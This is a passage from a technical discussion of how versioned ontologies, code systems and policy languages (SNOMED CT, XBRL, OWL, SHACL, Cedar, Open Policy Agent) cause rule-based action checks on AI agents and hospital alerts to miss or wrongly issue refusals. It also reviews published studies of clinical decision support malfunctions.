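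Retired codes are common enough to matter. *A Validation Tool (VaPCE) for Postcoordinated SNOMED CT Expressions* (Ohlsen, Hofer and Ingenerf, 2025) checked SNOMED CT expressions for 868 codes from a cancer classification and found retired concepts in 161 of the expressions. All of these concepts were replaced with valid alternatives. To find a retired concept's successor, the tool follows only SAME AS and REPLACED BY links.

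### A correct replacement that a rule still misses

Until January 2022, SNOMED CT contained the concept "Unfamiliar environment (environment)", with the code 224799004. The word in brackets shows which hierarchy a concept belongs to, and this one was grouped with places such as hospital wards. In a draft review, IHTSDO (2016), now called SNOMED International, had suggested that concepts such as "familiar environment" and "noisy environment" might be findings, since they record someone's judgement of a place rather than the place itself.

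The editors eventually agreed. They retired the concept and added a REPLACED BY link to a new one, "Unfamiliar environment (finding)" (1186687002). Find-A-Code's *Emotional environment 224787006* shows that the concept's parent and all twelve of that parent's children left the environment hierarchy on the same day.

Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent schedule room changes for patients with dementia. Each patient's record lists things that have made them confused. A rule sends the request to a nurse if the list includes anything under "environment". One patient's list includes the code 224799004.

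The hospital installs the new release and follows the link, so the patient's record now contains 1186687002. The replacement is correct because both concepts describe the same experience, but the new one is a clinical finding. Find-A-Code's *Unchallenging environment 1186686006* places a sibling of the new concept under "personal environment finding", several levels below "clinical finding". The rule searches under "environment" and finds nothing in the patient's list, so the agent can move the patient without asking a nurse.

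Let $D_1(p)$ be everything under a class $p$ in the old release and $D_2(p)$ everything under it in the new one. Replacing a code $c$ with its successor $c'$ leaves this kind of rule unchanged only if

$$c \in D_1(p) \iff c' \in D_2(p)$$

A REPLACED BY link is a statement about $c$ and $c'$ and doesn't mention $p$. Here $c$ was under "environment" and $c'$ is not.

The hospital could have handled the release in other ways, but most of them fail too:

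| What the hospital does | Does the rule still catch the case? |
|---|---|
| Installs the new release and leaves the old code in the record | No, because the retired concept has no parents |
| Also replaces the code in the record | No, because the successor is a finding |
| Leaves the old code and adds retired concepts to the query through their links | No, because the link leads to a finding, which the query doesn't return |
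| Replaces the code in the record and adds the successor to the rule by name | Yes |
| Keeps the old release and the old code | Yes, but the rule misses new records that use the successor |

A written-out value set would have worked better here than a computed one. If the rule had listed 224799004 itself, software that followed the link could have updated the rule and the record together.

The hierarchy's publisher, IHTSDO, could hardly have warned the hospital. Its draft acknowledged that changes might disrupt existing systems, but IHTSDO couldn't quantify the risk because little was known about who relied on the environment concepts. Better links would not have solved the problem in general. SNOMED International's *Historical Analytics*, a set of working notes from an advisory group, points out that these links record only retirements, so no link records the change when editors move or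 redefine a concept that stays active, as with the "fear of X" concepts.

### Company filings and their yearly taxonomies

Companies listed in the United States send their accounts to the SEC in XBRL, a format that labels each figure with an element from a taxonomy. Most use the taxonomy for US GAAP, the country's accounting rules. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes those rules, publishes a new release of the taxonomy every year. The SEC usually starts accepting the new release around March, and in the summer it stops accepting the one from two years earlier. Companies can therefore choose among three releases for a few months and between two for the rest of the year.

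Before the Board removes an element, it deprecates it, which means marking it as obsolete, with a date, but leaving it in the taxonomy for a time. The 2018 release deprecated "SalesRevenueNet", which many companies had used for their total sales, because a new accounting standard had changed how they recognised revenue. More specific elements replaced it, separating revenue that includes sales taxes from revenue that excludes them. Some companies used the general element "Revenues" instead.

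Suppose an agent that grants credit has a rule to refuse any customer whose revenue fell by more than 30% in the latest year. The rule reads revenue from the element "SalesRevenueNet", so it finds no new figures once a customer switches to another element. If the software takes the two most recent values it finds, it may keep comparing 2017 with 2016 and approve a customer whose sales have since collapsed.

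Another difficulty is that an element's full name includes the year of its release, so "Revenues" in the 2025 taxonomy and "Revenues" in the 2026 taxonomy are formally different elements. A rule that uses the full 2025 name matches nothing in a 2026 filing. Developers can avoid this by ignoring the year, but their software will then treat the two elements as the same even if the Board has changed the definition.

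Companies can also create their own elements, called extensions, when no standard element fits. For example, a credit rule might use a list of standard elements to add up a customer's loans to its own directors and owners. If the customer has created an element called "LoansToFoundersTrust", the rule leaves those loans out of the total. Next year's taxonomy may add a standard element for such loans, but the total will still exclude them until the customer adopts the new element.

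European rules reduce this problem by requiring listed companies to link most extensions in their main financial statements to the closest standard element with a wider meaning. Software can then at least identify an unfamiliar element as, for example, a kind of loan. The SEC has no equivalent requirement, so software that reads American filings has to rely on an extension's name, description and position in the accounts.

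The Financial Industry Business Ontology (FIBO), an OWL ontology of things like loans, securities and legal entities, handles names differently. The EDM Council, an industry association, develops FIBO and publishes it quarterly. The address of each release includes the quarter, but the class identifiers don't, so a rule about a FIBO class still refers to that class from one quarter to the next, even if the class's definition has changed.

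FIBO also comes in a production version, which contains only the parts its editors consider mature, and a development version, which includes work in progress. Two banks could both use the latest quarter's release and still have different classes. If one bank's agent sends the other a transaction labelled with a class that exists only in the development version, the receiving bank's check can't find that class in its production version.

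### What OWL records and what it leaves to others

In OWL, an ontology can have a general address, which should lead to the current version, and another address for a particular version. Its publisher can also record which version came before, whether the new one is compatible with it, and which classes are deprecated. These records are annotations, which have no effect on what a reasoner concludes. A reasoner uses a deprecated class like any other, and a note that two versions are compatible records only the publisher's opinion.

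An ontology can also import another, which adds the other's statements to its own, along with anything the other imports. If the payments ontology imports an ownership ontology by its general address, the imported statements may be different the next time the software loads them. If it imports a particular version, the statements stay the same as long as the publisher keeps that file available.

A missing class doesn't necessarily cause an error either. Suppose the new version of an imported ontology drops the class "sanctioned party", but the payments ontology still refers to it. A reasoner can still process those references, treating "sanctioned party" as a class with little information attached. It may derive no members for the class, in which case a rule that refuses payments to sanctioned parties won't stop any payments.

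Different parts of a system can also import different versions of the same ontology. The OWL standard advises against combining them, but much depends on whether the software checks. Suppose a regulator raises its ownership threshold from a quarter to half. The sanctions rules import the corrected version, while an older module for supplier risk still imports the previous one. When the software loads both, the reasoner works from all the statements together. If $\text{Cn}(O)$ is everything that an ontology $O$ entails, then

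$$\text{Cn}(O_1 \cup O_2) \supseteq \text{Cn}(O_1) \cup \text{Cn}(O_2)$$

so adding the new version can't cancel anything that followed from the old one. A company in which a sanctioned party owns 30% still counts as sanctioned, and the correction has no effect. The two thresholds don't contradict each other in logic, because every company that meets the higher one also meets the lower one, so the reasoner has no inconsistency to report.

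### Pinning a release or following the latest

A company can pin its action check to one release of a model or let it follow the latest. Pinning requires an exact identifier for the release. The Australian Digital Health Agency's *SNOMED CT-AU 31 January 2023 release note* (2023) provides one that includes both the national edition and its date.

Pinning makes the check predictable. The same proposed action, with the same facts, gets the same verdict in June as in January, and a test that the company ran before deployment stays valid. But a pinned model goes out of date as the world changes, and it lacks the new codes that other systems start to send. If a hospital had pinned its check to a 2021 release of SNOMED CT, the model would have no entry for 1186687002, so the rule about room changes could not use that code when it arrived in a record.

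Following the latest release avoids much of this, but it lets the publisher's editors change a company's rules without anyone at the company reviewing the result. Even a small risk per rule adds up. Suppose a check has 40 rules with computed value sets, and each monthly release has a 1% chance of altering any one of them in a way its authors would reject. If these chances are independent, the probability that a release damages at least one rule is

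$$1 - 0.99^{40} \approx 33\%$$

and over twelve releases it rises to about 99%. The 1% is invented, and a single edit can affect several related rules at once, which would make the damage rarer but more concentrated.

The latest release available to a system may also be fairly old. HL7's *Procedure Not Performed Reason* is a value set of reasons for not carrying out a medical procedure. Under its definition, software should use the latest version of SNOMED CT on the terminology server, which supplies the codes, rather than a fixed version. HL7's copy, generated on 18 December 2025, contains 389 concepts from the edition of 1 February 2025. A system that followed this definition could therefore use an edition ten months old and still have its rules change without review whenever someone updated the server.

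Australia's January 2023 edition was based on the July 2022 international edition. An Australian hospital and a foreign laboratory could therefore both have installed the newest release available to them that month and still had different sets of active concepts.

The payments company should pin the classes and general statements but let the sanctions list follow its source. The loading software then needs to report any entry that doesn't fit the pinned classes, such as a listed ship, instead of skipping it. The company also needs to log the exact release used for each verdict, because an auditor who reads "latest" a year later can't tell which rules the company applied.

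## What an action check decides when its model no longer fits

Suppose the company with the payments agent keeps a class called "group company" for the firms it owns. The agent may pay in advance only if the payee is a group company, and it may not pay sales commission to a group company. In March the company sells a subsidiary, Corran Freight, but nobody removes Corran from the class. In April the check lets the agent pay Corran €30,000 in advance, which is a missed refusal because Corran is now an outside firm. The same week, the check blocks a commission that Corran has earned, which is a false refusal.

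One out-of-date record caused both errors, because the two rules use the class in opposite ways.

### Three forms of rule

The table shows three common forms of rule and three ways a class can go wrong. A class usually becomes empty because a new release has retired its code.

| Form of rule | A new member is missing | A wrong member was added | The class has become empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse if the payee is a sanctioned party | Missed refusal: the agent pays a company that came under sanctions yesterday | False refusal: the check stops payments to a company that only shares a name with a sanctioned one | Missed refusals: the agent can pay every sanctioned party |
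| Pay only if the payee is an approved supplier | False refusal: a newly approved supplier goes unpaid | Missed refusal: the agent pays a company that failed its vetting | False refusals: the agent can't pay anyone |
| Refuse unless the file contains an accepted approval | False refusal: a manager signs with a new kind of electronic signature, which the model lacks | Missed refusal: the model counts a read receipt as an approval, so a payment that nobody approved goes through | False refusals: no payment goes through, whatever its file contains |

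The pattern follows from how the refusals change as the class grows. Let $R(C)$ be the set of actions that a rule refuses when its class has the members $C$. For the sanctions rule, a larger class means more refusals:

$$C \subseteq C' \;\Rightarrow\; R(C) \subseteq R(C')$$

For the other two rules, a larger class means fewer:

$$C \subseteq C' \;\Rightarrow\; R(C') \subseteq R(C)$$

The class is too small when a member is missing, with an empty class as the extreme case, and too large when it includes something that doesn't belong. This assumes the check treats anything the model doesn't place in the class as outside it.

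The supplier rule and the approval rule err in the same direction but can do different amounts of damage. A wrong entry under "approved supplier" affects only payments to that company. A wrong entry under "accepted approval", such as a read receipt, can affect any payment, because any file might contain one. A kind of approval missing from the model does no harm if the file also contains a kind that the model has. The stop-smoking alert from earlier worked like the approval rule, with the nasal spray as the wrong entry.

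A rule's wording can be misleading about its form. In a closed world, "pay only if the payee is not a sanctioned party" stops the same payments as the sanctions rule in the table. A quick test is whether every payment would go through if the class were empty. If so, missing members cause missed refusals.

Many rules use more than one class, and gaps in different classes can cause different errors. Suppose a rule refuses payments to high-risk countries unless the payee is an approved supplier. If a high-risk country is missing from the model, the check allows payments it should refuse, while a missing supplier makes it refuse payments it should allow. An exception inside a class definition has a similar effect. If the definition of "sanctioned party" excludes companies with a government licence, a missing licence makes the class too large.

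### When an output is valid unless the ontology rules it out

Tuan and Sanyal's proposed validator would test what a language model produces against an ontology $O$. For an output $a$, the condition is

$$\text{valid}(a, O) \iff O \not\models \neg a$$

where $O \models \neg a$ means that the ontology entails the negation of $a$. In other words, an output passes if adding it to the ontology would cause no contradiction. Tuan and Sanyal suggest translating the relevant parts of the domain model into OWL and running a standard reasoner such as HermiT.

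Let $a$ be "Harrow is a permitted payee", and suppose the ontology states that no sanctioned party is a permitted payee. If the ontology also contains the earlier statements about Delmar and ownership, it entails that Harrow is not a permitted payee, so the output fails and the payment stops.

An ontology that lacks some statements it should have will accept every output that the full ontology accepts, and possibly more. The proof needs only the definition of entailment. An interpretation is a complete description of a possible situation, in which every statement is either true or false. $\text{Int}(O)$ is the set of interpretations in which all the statements of an ontology $O$ are true. $O$ entails a statement if that statement is true in every interpretation in $\text{Int}(O)$.

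Let $O^-$ be the ontology with some of its statements missing. An interpretation that makes everything in $O$ true also makes everything in $O^-$ true, so

$$O^- \subseteq O \;\Rightarrow\; \text{Int}(O) \subseteq \text{Int}(O^-)$$

Suppose $O^- \models \neg a$. Then $\neg a$ is true throughout $\text{Int}(O^-)$, and therefore throughout the smaller set $\text{Int}(O)$, which means that $O \models \neg a$. So the full ontology refuses everything that the incomplete one refuses. Put the other way round,

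$$\text{valid}(a, O) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{valid}(a, O^-)$$

If the ontology loses the statement that Delmar owns 60% of Harrow, a payment to Harrow passes the check, because some interpretations of the remaining statements make Harrow a permitted payee. With an empty ontology, the check would refuse only outputs that contradict themselves.

Under this condition, a model that merely lacks recent facts can cause missed refusals but never false ones. The check also returns "valid" both for a payee that the company has checked and for one that the ontology doesn't mention.

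The proof relies on monotonicity, which means that removing statements never adds entailments. The standard description logics, the family of logics behind OWL, are monotonic, but software that treats unstated facts as false is not. If such software loses the record that Harrow passed its screening, it infers that Harrow has not passed, and a rule that requires screening will then stop a legitimate payment.

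The proof also covers only missing statements. By the same argument with the roles reversed, adding a false statement to an otherwise correct ontology can add refusals but not remove any. But an out-of-date model often has both problems. Suppose Delmar sells its stake in Harrow and buys a majority of Tane, and nobody records either deal. The ontology now contains one false statement and lacks one true one, so it is neither a subset nor a superset of the correct ontology. The check wrongly refuses payments to Harrow and wrongly accepts payments to Tane.

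When a general statement has changed and one version implies the other, a check that still uses the old version errs in only one direction. For example, if a regulator has lowered an ownership threshold, the check's only errors are allowing actions it should refuse, and if the regulator has raised the threshold, its only errors are refusing actions it should allow.

A wrong addition can also make the ontology contradict itself. For example, an editor might add that Harrow is a permitted payee but leave the statements that make it a sanctioned party. A contradictory ontology entails every statement, including the negation of every output, so the validator would refuse every output until someone fixed the contradiction.

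A stricter condition would accept an output only if the ontology entails it:

$$\text{allow}(a, O) \iff O \models a$$

By the same proof, missing statements can now cause only false refusals, while false additions can cause the check to allow actions it should refuse. A contradictory ontology would allow everything, unless the software stopped when it found the contradiction. Without the statements of completeness described earlier, the stricter condition would stop almost every payment.

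Tuan and Sanyal's proposal contains tests of both kinds. Besides meeting the logical condition, a compliant output must, among other things, use domain terms that are defined in the ontology and make regulatory claims that refer to frameworks on the ontology's list. If a new payments regulation takes effect and nobody adds it to the ontology, an output that correctly cites the regulation fails the list test. An output that violates the regulation still passes the logical test, because the ontology doesn't contain the rule it breaks.

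### A SHACL rule about an empty class

A rule in SHACL, the web standard for conditions on data, usually names a target class and some conditions, and the software tests each member of the class. The current standard, which the web standards body W3C published in 2017, combines the problems found for each member into one set:

$$\text{results}(C) = \bigcup_{x \in C} \text{results}(x)$$

If this set is empty, the software reports that the data conform. The set is empty when the class has no members, because there is nothing to combine.

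Suppose a rule targets the class "sanctioned payment" and requires each payment in it to have a government licence. If a new release of the model replaces the class with "restricted payment", the rule tests nothing, and the software reports that the data conform even when a payment has no licence. The standard doesn't require anyone to declare the target class, so a rule about a class that no longer exists raises no error.

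A class can also appear empty when the company's links between classes are missing from the data under test, which is where software following the standard looks for them. If "charter payment is a kind of sanctioned payment" is in a separate ontology file that wasn't loaded with the data, the rule skips charter payments. W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026), a January draft of the next version, recommends that software offer an option to read such links from the rules file as well.

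SHACL can also express the opposite form, in which a rule targets all payments and requires every payee to be an approved supplier. If the "approved supplier" category becomes empty, every payee fails the check. A payment with no recorded payee would still pass, because there is no value to test, unless the rule also requires at least one payee.

Some software makers warn their users about this. Franz's manual for its AllegroGraph database describes a run that printed "Conforms" because the name of a graph (a named set of data) was wrongly capitalised, so the software found no rules to apply. The output also showed that zero items had been checked, and the manual calls such a result "likely bogus". Cognite's data-quality tool can print a warning when a rule's class has no members, but its manual notes that many data models have classes without any data. Somebody therefore has to know which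 classes should never be empty, such as "sanctioned party", and which may be empty on most days, such as "payment awaiting a licence".

### A Cedar prohibition that raises an error

Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) present Cedar, a language that lets developers write authorisation rules as separate policies instead of in the application's code. Amazon Web Services (AWS) now also uses it for AI agents. In AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the policies control which tools an agent can use, and one example policy lets a single named user process small refunds.

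A Cedar policy either permits or forbids something. Here is a pair for the payments agent, in which "resource" stands for the payee:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { resource.status == "sanctioned" };
```

According to Cedar's security guide, Cedar denies a request unless some policy permits it, a single applicable "forbid" overrides any number of permits, and Cedar ignores any policy that raises an error.

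Suppose the company's developers rename the field "status" to "listing". The "forbid" policy now reads a field that doesn't exist, which raises an error, so Cedar ignores the policy. The "permit" policy still applies, and the agent can pay a sanctioned party. If a "permit" policy raises an error instead, the request loses its permission and Cedar denies it.

According to a comment in Cedar's source code, skipping the policy that produced an error is currently the only way Cedar handles errors, although its developers debated others. Denying every request that produced an error would be safer in this example, but it would also let one broken policy stop a lot of legitimate work. Cedar reports the errors with its decision, and One Cloud Please, a practitioner's blog, suggests that developers consider overriding an "allow" that comes with errors.

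Preventing the error doesn't necessarily prevent the missed refusal. Suppose the status field is optional because new suppliers don't have one yet. A policy can test whether the field exists before reading it, and either of these conditions would do so:

```
when   { resource has status && resource.status == "sanctioned" }
unless { resource has status && resource.status == "clear" }
```

Neither form raises an error if the payee's status is missing. With "when", the condition is false, so the prohibition doesn't apply and the payment goes through. With "unless", the prohibition applies to everyone who isn't shown to be clear, so the payment stops. The blog uses "unless" for a similar prohibition.

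### An undefined value in Open Policy Agent

Open Policy Agent is an open-source engine that evaluates rules written in the Rego language. When a rule refers to a field that the request doesn't contain, the value is undefined. According to Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language*, any comparison with an undefined value is also undefined, and a rule with an undefined condition produces no result. The table shows the results for a payee whose status field is missing.

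| Rule | Result if the status is missing |
|---|---|
| `deny if input.payee.status == "sanctioned"` | No refusal |
| `deny if input.payee.status != "clear"` | No refusal |
| `deny if not input.payee.status == "clear"` | Refusal |
| `default allow := false` with `allow if input.payee.status == "clear"` | Refusal |

The rule with `!=` is the easiest to get wrong. When there is no status to compare, the comparison is undefined and the rule does nothing, even though it reads as if it refuses everyone who isn't clear. The version with `not` works because `not` succeeds when the expression after it is undefined.

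The documentation gives a similar example from Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines. A rule is meant to block programs from untrusted sources, but its author has misspelled a field name. A request with two forbidden programs produces an empty list, which the documentation calls "indistinguishable" from the result for a request with no violations. In another example, a rule fails to refuse a user because the username is missing, even though the rule needs the username only for its error message.

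Empty lists can also cause trouble, because a condition on every item in a list is true when the list has no items. For example, a rule that allows a payment if every owner of the payee is clear would allow a payment to a company with no owners listed.

The program that asks for the decision also has to handle missing results. Open Policy Agent's *REST API Reference* specifies that when a decision is undefined, the server sends its usual success code and omits the result. A payment program that stops only when it receives a "deny" will then go ahead. HashiCorp's policy language, Sentinel, instead treats a policy's undefined final result as false, and the calling program can find out that an undefined value was the cause.

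### What a schema check finds beforehand

A schema lists the fields that rules can use and the type of value in each, such as text or a number. Cedar and Open Policy Agent can compare rules with a schema before anyone puts them into use. SHACL software can check whether a file of rules follows the language's syntax, though the standard doesn't require it to. These checks find some effects of a changed model and miss others:

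| Change in the model | Cedar | Open Policy Agent | SHACL syntax check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A field has a new name, and the rule uses the old one | Error | Error | Finds nothing |
| The model drops a class that the rule names | Error | Error if the class was a field, nothing if it was a text value | Finds nothing |
| The text "sanctioned" becomes "restricted" | Finds nothing | Finds nothing | Finds nothing |
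| A newly sanctioned company is missing | Finds nothing | Finds nothing | Finds nothing |

The third row matters a lot for domain models because retired categories often appear in rules as text values. A rule that looks for "sanctioned" still compares text with text, so it passes a type check even if no payee has that status any more. Open Policy Agent uses JSON Schema, which can list a field's permitted values, but the engine's checker doesn't support that feature.

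W3C's August draft of SHACL 1.2 classes a file of rules as badly formed if the file imports two versions of the same set of rules.

The table also applies only if someone has updated the schema and run the check again. Otherwise, an old rule still passes validation against the old schema, and the mismatch appears only when a request arrives in the new format. In an example from Cedar's documentation, the schema gives each employee a "name" and a numerical job level. A policy that uses both attributes passes validation. When a request then describes an employee with a "firstName" and the job level "admin", the policy raises an error and Cedar ignores it in making the decision.

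Cedar's developers have proved that a valid policy won't raise most kinds of error if the requests follow the schema, and they provide optional tools to check that requests do. A missing record can still cause an error. Suppose a "forbid" policy looks up the status of a payee's owner. Harrow's record names Delmar as its owner, but the application hasn't loaded Delmar's record. The policy raises an error, Cedar ignores the policy, and the payment can go through even though the policy passed validation.

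A schema check can't test whether a rule matches its purpose either. In the AWS refund example, the stated limit is "$500 or less", but the policy requires the amount to be below 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. Both versions of the rule are valid under the same schema.

### Refusing by default

Most of these missed refusals happened because the agent could act unless a rule stopped it, and the rule did nothing. If the agent can act only when a rule permits it, an empty class, an error or a missing field leads to a refusal. As noted earlier, people are also more likely to notice a false refusal than a missed one. Open Policy Agent's *Rego Keyword Examples* recommends a default of "false" so that a request with missing fields gets a refusal instead of an undefined result.

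The same example also shows the drawback. Its rule requires a field called "admin" with the value "true", but the request contains a list of roles that includes "admin", so it is denied. The user is probably an administrator and would stay locked out until someone updated the rule or the request.

A company can estimate when that cost is worth paying. Let $p$ be the chance that an action the model doesn't cover should be refused, $c_M$ the cost of a missed refusal and $c_F$ the cost of a false one. Refusing is cheaper on average if

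$$p > \frac{c_F}{c_M + c_F}$$

Suppose a sanctions breach costs €500,000 and a delayed payment costs €200. Refusing payments the model doesn't cover is then worthwhile if more than about one in 2,500 of them should be stopped. Refusal is harder to justify where inaction is dangerous. For example, blocking an agent from reordering insulin because the model lacks a new brand could harm a patient.

A company's rules can allow actions by default even when the product enforcing them denies by default. Cedar denies any request that no policy permits, but in the payments example one policy permitted all payments and another forbade payments to sanctioned parties. When the second policy failed, the first still permitted the payment, so Cedar's default denial didn't apply. To benefit from that default, the company would have to permit only payments to approved suppliers.

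Refusing by default protects the company from payees that the model doesn't contain, but it doesn't help when the model wrongly classifies something as permitted. Cedar's security guide describes a policy that gives permissions to the username "alice". If Alice leaves and another Alice takes the same username, the new Alice gets her predecessor's permissions. The guide recommends identifiers that nobody can reuse, which fixes that case. That wouldn't help with Harrow, which keeps its code and its place among the approved suppliers after Delmar buys it, so the check would still allow payments to it.

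Frequent false refusals also create pressure for exceptions. Suppose 205 of a month's payments have no matching permission, and 5 of those should be stopped. At the same costs, refusing the 200 legitimate payments costs €40,000 a month, while permitting the other 5 would cost €2.5 million. Refusing all 205 is clearly the better policy, but staff see 200 delayed payments every month, and a fine for a breach might come years later or never. Someone may well add a rule that permits any payment under €5,000. That rule would let small payments through again, including those to sanctioned parties, and it may stay in force after the company has filled the gaps in its model.

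Escalating these payments to a person would make each false refusal less harmful, since a reviewer can release a harmless payment within minutes. But only about one in 41 should be stopped, and a reviewer who has just approved 40 harmless payments may not look closely at the next. Refusing by default therefore works best when the model has few enough gaps that people can properly investigate each refusal.

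## Evidence from hospital alerts that stopped working

Hospital alerts are the best-documented case of rules that failed because the codes they used changed. Hospitals log each time an alert appears, so researchers can find out years later roughly when a rule went wrong.

In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four faulty alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The hospital had written its own outpatient record system, so the researchers could read the source code and interview the developers.

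They also estimated how many alerts each fault had added or suppressed. They set aside the days when the alert was faulty and fitted a straight line to the rest, with an adjustment for weekends, when far fewer alerts appear. In symbols, the expected number of alerts on day $d$ is

$$\hat{y}_d = \beta_0 + \beta_1 d + \beta_2 w_d$$

where $w_d$ is 1 at weekends and 0 on weekdays, and $\beta_1$ allows for growth over the years. If $y_d$ is the actual number and $F$ is the set of faulty days, the effect of the fault is

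$$\sum_{d \in F} \left(y_d - \hat{y}_d\right)$$

The estimate assumes that a working alert would have followed the same trend line. This assumption is reasonable for a fault lasting a few days, but less so for one lasting three years.

### The amiodarone alert

Amiodarone treats irregular heartbeats and commonly makes the thyroid underactive, so the hospital wanted patients on the drug to have a thyroid test every year. The alert reminded the doctor if a patient had taken amiodarone for at least a year and had not had the test in the past year.

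In November 2009, the record system's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099. Nobody updated the alert rule, which still checked for 40. In February 2013, one of the researchers happened to choose this alert as an example while demonstrating the system to colleagues. It did not appear for several test patients who had been on the drug for more than a year and had never had a thyroid test. The hospital fixed the rule the next day.

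During the faulty period the alert appeared 23,519 times, compared with an expected 33,293, so about 9,774 alerts (29%) were missing. The number of patients affected is probably much smaller, because the same alert can appear many times for one patient.

This was a versioning failure. The rule and the drug list now used different codes for the same drug, although neither the drug nor the medical advice had changed.

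The decline was gradual because patients who were already taking amiodarone kept code 40 in their records, and the alert still worked for them. Only patients who started the drug after the change had code 7099. The alert also requires a year on the drug, so none of these new patients should have triggered it before November 2010, and the fault had no effect for the first year. After that, alerts declined slowly as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and those with the new code replaced them.

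A simple model gives an idea of the speed. Suppose the number of patients on amiodarone is constant and they stop taking it at a rate of $q$ per year. The share of the expected alerts that still appear $t$ years after the code change is then

$$s(t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t \le 1 \\ e^{-q(t-1)} & \text{if } t > 1 \end{cases}$$

The average of $s(t)$ over the three and a quarter years of the fault matches the observed 71% if $q$ is about 0.55, which means that about 42% of patients stop each year. On these assumptions, the alerts fell by 4% or 5% a month after the first year. By February 2013, the alert would have been missing for about seven in ten of the patients who needed it, compared with 29% over the whole period.

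### A drug class with nothing in it

Another of the hospital's alerts concerned antiplatelet drugs, such as aspirin, which make blood clots less likely. It appeared for patients with coronary artery disease who were not taking any of these drugs and had no medical reason to avoid them. The rule referred to drug classes instead of listing individual drugs so that it would be easier to maintain, and a separate classification service supplied the drugs in each class.

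In 2012 the server hosting this service restarted, and a database problem followed. The service began returning no drugs for the antiplatelet classes, so the alert appeared for patients with coronary artery disease who were already taking aspirin. Over 19 days it appeared 94,343 times instead of the expected 24,751. Users complained almost at once, but the teams took weeks to trace the cause.

Membership in the class exempted patients from the reminder, so the empty class produced needless alerts. The classification had not gone out of date, but a rule behaves the same way whether a service is broken or a new release has emptied the class.

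A similar failure elsewhere had the opposite effect. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) describes a hospital that used an outside service to judge whether doctors' orders for scans were appropriate. For four days the service's answers did not reach the record system, so no alerts appeared, and nobody complained. The hospital learned of the fault only because its monitoring software showed that the alerts had dropped from more than 1,000 a day to none.

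### Two Brigham faults with other causes

After finding the amiodarone fault, the Brigham team plotted the daily counts for all 201 active alerts and looked for odd patterns. One alert that stood out reminded doctors to order a lead test for two-year-olds, in a state that requires regular lead testing of children. In 2009 it slowed abruptly, then stopped, and did not resume until 2011. Similar alerts for children aged one, three and four continued normally.

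The cause was hard to find. Staff kept a log of rule changes by hand, and it contained no edit to this rule since 2006. The system's automatic log, which few people knew about, contained signs that somebody had edited the rule, but a software fault made it impossible to reconstruct the edits. The team eventually had old backup tapes restored and found two extra conditions in the rule, on the patient's gender and smoking status, with no values filled in. The system treated these unfinished conditions as false, so the alert could not appear. Somebody later removed the conditions, again without recording the change.

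The fault suppressed an estimated 176,708 alerts over 850 days, or about 208 a day. This is by far the largest loss in the series, but it was caused by an editing error. No code had changed, and the domain model was not out of date. Wright and colleagues suspect that someone meant to edit a different rule and opened this one by mistake.

In the last case, programmers tidied up some code as part of a software upgrade. The change should not have affected the alerts, but it made many of them appear for the wrong patients. The record of a healthy two-month-old boy filled up with reminders about mammograms, Pap smears and cholesterol tests. The system produced about 1.24 million alerts, while the model predicted 381,000. Many users reported the problem immediately, and the hospital fixed it within days.

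### How common these faults are

Wright and colleagues found only two earlier reports of similar faults, both more than 20 years old. They sent a survey to a mailing list for chief medical information officers, mostly doctors responsible for a hospital's computer systems, to find out whether other hospitals had the same trouble. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had seen at least one malfunction, and 19 saw them at least about once a year. Changes to codes or data fields had contributed to malfunctions at 18 of the 29 sites, and software upgrades had contributed at 18. None of the officers was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users.

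The researchers acknowledge that the sample was not representative. Officers with a malfunction to report may have been more likely to answer. The survey is good evidence that the Brigham was not unusual in having such faults, but it can't establish how many hospitals have them.

The 2018 study collected 68 malfunctions from 14 sites across the United States, through interviews, surveys, alert logs and doctors' comments. It classified each by its cause, how someone discovered it, when it began and what it did to the alert. These are the causes:

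| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Someone built a sound design incorrectly | 14 |
| The design itself was wrong, for example because it left out a group of drugs | 11 |
| A new code or term came into use and nobody updated the rule | 10 |
| The record software had a defect | 10 |
| Something went wrong when staff moved the rule between computer systems, such as from testing to live use | 7 |
| The possible values of a code, or their meaning, changed | 6 |
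| An outside service failed | 4 |
| The alert's text did not match its logic | 3 |
| Someone wrongly switched a rule on or off, or forgot to | 2 |
| An edit to a shared component, such as a value set, altered another rule | 1 |

New codes and changed values account for 16 of the 68, or about a quarter. In one changed-value case, a system switched from storing weights in pounds to storing them in kilograms, which broke rules that used weight in a calculation.

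Most of the 16 probably resemble the amiodarone case, where only the computer's way of recording something changed, but at least one began with a change in the world. When Equetro, a new brand of the drug carbamazepine, reached the US market, a medical centre added it to its drug list so that doctors could prescribe it. But nobody added it to the rule that reminded doctors to check the level of carbamazepine in a patient's blood, so the reminder appeared only for patients on the older brands. The varenicline fault was the reverse, because the value set included a new product that didn't belong.

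People volunteered most of the cases in the table, so it contains the faults that somebody noticed and remembered, and can't be read as a set of rates. Several of the examples also match the Brigham cases, so the two studies are not independent.

A separate team checked whether commercial systems had the same problem. In *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017) examined five years of data on 226 alerts at a hospital in Portland, Oregon, which used software from Epic, a large supplier. One expert looked at a graph of every alert and identified 21 odd patterns. Four were malfunctions, eight had legitimate explanations, and the team could not explain the other nine, partly because editing a rule overwrote its earlier versions. Neither the hospital's users nor its analysts had noticed any of the four malfunctions.

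Two of the four involved a record or category that a rule depended on:

- The hospital wanted doctors to order the anticoagulant enoxaparin through a special form. It created a dummy entry in the drug list, and choosing that entry triggered an alert that led to the form. During routine maintenance, pharmacy staff made a new list with the real drug in it instead of the dummy. The alert fell from between 60 and 100 appearances a month to fewer than 10.
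- An alert about recording patients' height applied to one cancer clinic, which the rule identified by its department in the system. The hospital discontinued that department, and the alerts stopped. Departments in this software are mainly units for billing and scheduling, so one can disappear with almost no visible change in the building.

The third malfunction was a flu vaccination alert that nobody switched on for two winters, because the analyst who normally did it was on leave both times. The fourth followed an edit to a rule about antiplatelet drugs. The edit should have produced fewer alerts, but the number at least doubled, and nobody could explain why.

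Kassakian and colleagues estimate from these figures that a hospital with more than 200 alerts would find one or two malfunctions a year. Their estimate is probably too low, given the nine unexplained patterns.

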